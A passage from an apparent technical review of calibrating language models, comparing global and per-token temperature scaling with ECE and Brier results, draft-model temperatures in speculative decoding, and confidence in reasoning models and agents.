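With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a large vocabulary, $c$ is almost exactly $a$. With $a = 0.8$, the confidence is 0.97 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.73 for $\alpha = 0.6$. The loss can therefore lead to good calibration, but only if $\alpha$ is set correctly.

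Real probabilities are less even. Take a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens in which the top token has a logit of 15, one rival has 13 and all the others have 0. The top token is right 80% of the time, and the rival is right the other 20%. Ordinary NLL is lowest at a temperature of 1.01, which leaves the confidence at 0.87. A much higher temperature would give too much probability to the thousands of irrelevant tokens. Xie and colleagues' loss is lowest at a temperature of 1.28, where the confidence is 0.68. If a test compares only the two plausible tokens, as multiple-choice tests compare only the answer letters, the confidence becomes 0.88 with NLL and 0.83 with theirs, which is closer to the accuracy of 0.80.

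Xie and colleagues fitted their method to general instructions and tested it on three other tasks: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), trivia (TriviaQA) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). For the last two, the confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the answer. The table gives the ECE without correction, with a global temperature and with ATS:

| Model | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
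|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.298, 0.270, 0.125 | 0.221, 0.187, 0.069 | 0.507, 0.492, 0.197 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | 0.141, 0.093, 0.050 | 0.272, 0.269, 0.254 | 0.372, 0.313, 0.165 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | 0.228, 0.175, 0.092 | 0.150, 0.065, 0.061 | 0.484, 0.443, 0.192 |

ATS had a lower ECE than the global temperature in all nine cases, often by a wide margin. It took about six hours to fit on one GPU and made each run of the model about 8% slower.

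The results are weaker by Brier score. For Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU, the score was 0.313 without correction, 0.295 with the global temperature and 0.227 with ATS. The model's accuracy was 47.4%, so a constant confidence of 0.474 would have scored 0.249, which only ATS beat. On TruthfulQA, where accuracy was 32.2%, ATS scored 0.264, worse than the 0.218 that a constant confidence of 0.322 would have scored. For the 13-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, ATS had a slightly lower ECE than the global temperature but a worse Brier score, 0.200 compared with 0.185.

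### How much of the gain comes from the loss

Xie and colleagues also trained their added layer with other losses and tested it on MMLU. The ECE was 0.226 with cross-entropy, 0.149 with cross-entropy and label smoothing, and 0.125 with their own loss. Moving from a global temperature to one per token, both fitted with cross-entropy, would then lower the ECE from 0.270 to 0.226. Switching from cross-entropy to their own loss lowers it by a further 0.101, about 70% of the total improvement.

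Xie and colleagues did not fit a global temperature with their own loss, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the loss and how much from the separate temperatures. If a global temperature fitted with that loss had reached an ECE of about 0.13, the separate temperatures would have added almost nothing. Much of the advantage of the flexible margin-based temperatures for image classifiers similarly came from the loss.

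Other results also suggest that the amount of smoothing matters more than the details of the predictor. A linear function of the hidden state achieved an ECE of 0.140, close to the full layer's 0.125. Changing $\alpha$ made a larger difference, with an ECE of 0.197 at $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.125 at 0.5 and 0.113 at 0.6. Xie and colleagues kept 0.5 because 0.6 made results on TriviaQA worse, and they saw underconfidence beginning to appear.

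They argue that cross-entropy can raise the confidence of wrong predictions and that their loss never does. That is true of the loss's target for each wrong prediction, but the fitted method can still raise the confidence of wrong predictions because the added layer has to give similar temperatures to tokens with similar hidden states. If most of those tokens are predicted correctly, the wrong predictions among them can become more confident too.

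The global temperature was also at a disadvantage because Xie and colleagues fitted it to every token of general answers, rather than to the letters that answer multiple-choice questions. A temperature fitted to a few hundred held-out MMLU questions might have done much better. They justify their choice by arguing that people use chatbots for too many tasks to calibrate each one separately. That is a good reason to test transfer between tasks, but it doesn't show whether a developer with one known task needs a temperature for each token.

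Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, come close to the missing experiment. They consider both cross-entropy and Xie and colleagues' loss for a global temperature as well as for ATS. The test used three models with seven or eight billion parameters on questions with short answers. For each question they sampled several responses and grouped those with the same meaning. One of their confidence measures adds up the length-normalised probabilities in each group,

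$$s(C) = \sum_{y \in C} p(y)^{1/|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in response $y$, and divides by the total for all groups. If seven responses mean "Shylock" and score 0.9 each, and three mean "Jessica" and score 0.8 each, the confidence in "Shylock" is 6.3/8.7, or 0.72.

A single fitted temperature gave better calibration than ATS and separated right answers from wrong ones better. Lamb and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Most tokens are filler, such as "the" and "of", and a flexible predictor can lower its loss by adjusting those without improving the tokens that carry the meaning. Here the fitted temperature also changed which responses the model produced, so it affected their variety as well as correcting calibration. The result therefore doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues' figures for fixed answers, but it shows that the advantage of ATS is not general.

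### Draft models and an ideal temperature for each token

A study of speculative decoding, a method for speeding up large language models, gives a clear view of what a temperature for each token could achieve. Large language models are slow because they produce one token per run. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single run. If the large model gives a proposed token probability $p$ and the draft model gives it $q$, the software accepts the token with probability $p/q$, or always if $p$ is at least $q$. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from an adjusted distribution. The final text has exactly the same probability distribution as text generated by the large model alone.

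The chance of accepting a token is the overlap between the two distributions:

$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \min(p_k, q_k)$$

Suppose a large model's probabilities for three tokens are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and a smaller draft model's are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Their overlap, the sum of the smaller probability for each token, is 0.80. A temperature of 0.6 changes the draft model's probabilities to 0.75, 0.17 and 0.07, which raises the overlap to 0.95.

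In *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that most draft models are underconfident in this sense. They tested nine pairs of models on mathematics, programming and conversation. A single temperature between 0.4 and 0.6 was close to the best for most pairs and typically produced 5% to 10% more tokens per check. For GPT-OSS-120B with the draft model EAGLE-3, tokens per check rose from 3.1 to 3.4.

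They then trained a small network to predict a temperature for each token from the draft model's hidden state. For comparison, they calculated an ideal result by looking at the large model's probabilities and choosing the best of six temperatures at every position. The table gives the estimated number of tokens per check:

| Temperature of the draft model | GPT-OSS-120B, EAGLE-3 | GPT-OSS-120B, DFlash | Qwen3.6-35B, DSpark |
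|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.07 | 3.63 | 4.07 |
| One per task | 3.51 | 4.08 | 4.48 |
| Learned for each token | 3.51 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| Ideal for each token | 4.06 | 4.76 | 4.92 |

The learned temperatures closed at most 5% of the gap between a single temperature and the ideal. Adding the large model's most recent available hidden state to the network's inputs barely helped. A simpler version, which chose only between temperatures of 0 and 1, did worse than a single temperature. Scaling each of the seven most likely tokens separately, a form of Dirichlet calibration, also brought no noticeable gain.

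No predictor could fully recover the ideal, because it depends on probabilities that the large model has not yet computed when the draft model makes its proposal. Liu and colleagues still had favourable conditions for learning, since they could compare the draft model with the large model's full distribution at every position, whereas ordinary calibration has only one true token.

Liu and colleagues aimed for agreement with another model, not correctness. A draft model that perfectly matches a large model also copies its mistakes and overconfidence, so the study can't show that ATS fails at the task it was designed for. But its baseline is fairer than the one Xie and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues chose the single temperature for each task by the same measure they used to judge the learned temperatures, and the advantage of the learned temperatures then almost disappeared.

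### Reasoning models and probability on one token

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which changes the meaning of the final token's probability. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is C", the letter that follows repeats that answer, and its probability is close to 1 even when the reasoning is wrong.

Müller and colleagues measured the probabilities that 20 open models from five providers assigned to answer letters. Training to follow instructions often concentrated nearly all the probability on one letter, although Mistral's models were an exception. Reasoning models differed by family. In gpt-oss and Magistral, the reasoning settled on one option early, and the final probabilities were as concentrated as in other instruction-trained models. In DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the reasoning covered several options at length, and the probabilities stayed more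 spread out, with calibration about as good as in the pretrained models or better. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this but could not test it.

They argue that temperature scaling cannot repair the concentrated probabilities because it can't restore information that the scores no longer contain. They did not test this, and whether it holds depends on what information remains in the logits. With two options, confidences of 0.999, 0.9999 and 0.99999 look the same in a reliability diagram, but their logit gaps are 6.9, 9.2 and 11.5. A temperature of 5 turns them into 0.80, 0.86 and 0.91. If answers with larger gaps are more often correct, scaling can recover useful confidences. If the size of the gap is unrelated to accuracy, or the software has rounded every confidence to 1, a temperature can at best produce a constant confidence that matches the overall accuracy.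 Computing the AUROC before scaling shows which case applies.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) shows how rescaling a nearly constant confidence can worsen calibration. A temperature of 0.50, fitted on clear images, cut the ECE on those images from 0.090 to 0.002. It also helped in most other conditions, but in severe low light it raised the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. This temperature raises a two-class confidence of 0.90 to 0.99, which improves calibration when almost every answer is right but worsens it when most are wrong.

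More reasoning can also shift calibration within the same model. In one subject area, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between low and high reasoning settings. The study links this to models becoming more confident in answers that stayed wrong. A temperature fitted at one setting may therefore be too low at another.

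Repeated self-correction has a similar effect. *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Calibration in Self-Improving Large Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that two models became more overconfident as they criticised and revised their own MMLU answers over several rounds. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a much higher ECE than the older Llama-2-7b-Chat. This differs from Müller and colleagues' favourable results for the DeepSeek family, but those came from larger models that could finish long chains of reasoning, while this experiment limited reasoning to 512 tokens. Huang, Li and colleagues also tried a learned temperature at different stages. Their abstract reports the lowest ECE when they recalibrated after every round, but their introduction reports it for a single calibration at the end, so the best time to calibrate is unclear from the paper.

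For agents, which carry out long tasks by using software, the relevant confidence is the probability that the whole task succeeds. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) applies two-class temperature scaling to this probability and sets $T$ to 15 whenever the NLL has no finite minimum. This can easily happen with hard tasks. If an agent always reports a confidence of 0.9 but succeeds on only 30% of its tasks, the correct confidence is 0.3. Temperature scaling can't lower the confidence below 0.5 without an added offset, as in Platt scaling, so the NLL keeps falling as $T$ grows and the confidence approaches 0.5. At $T = 15$, the confidence is 0.54.
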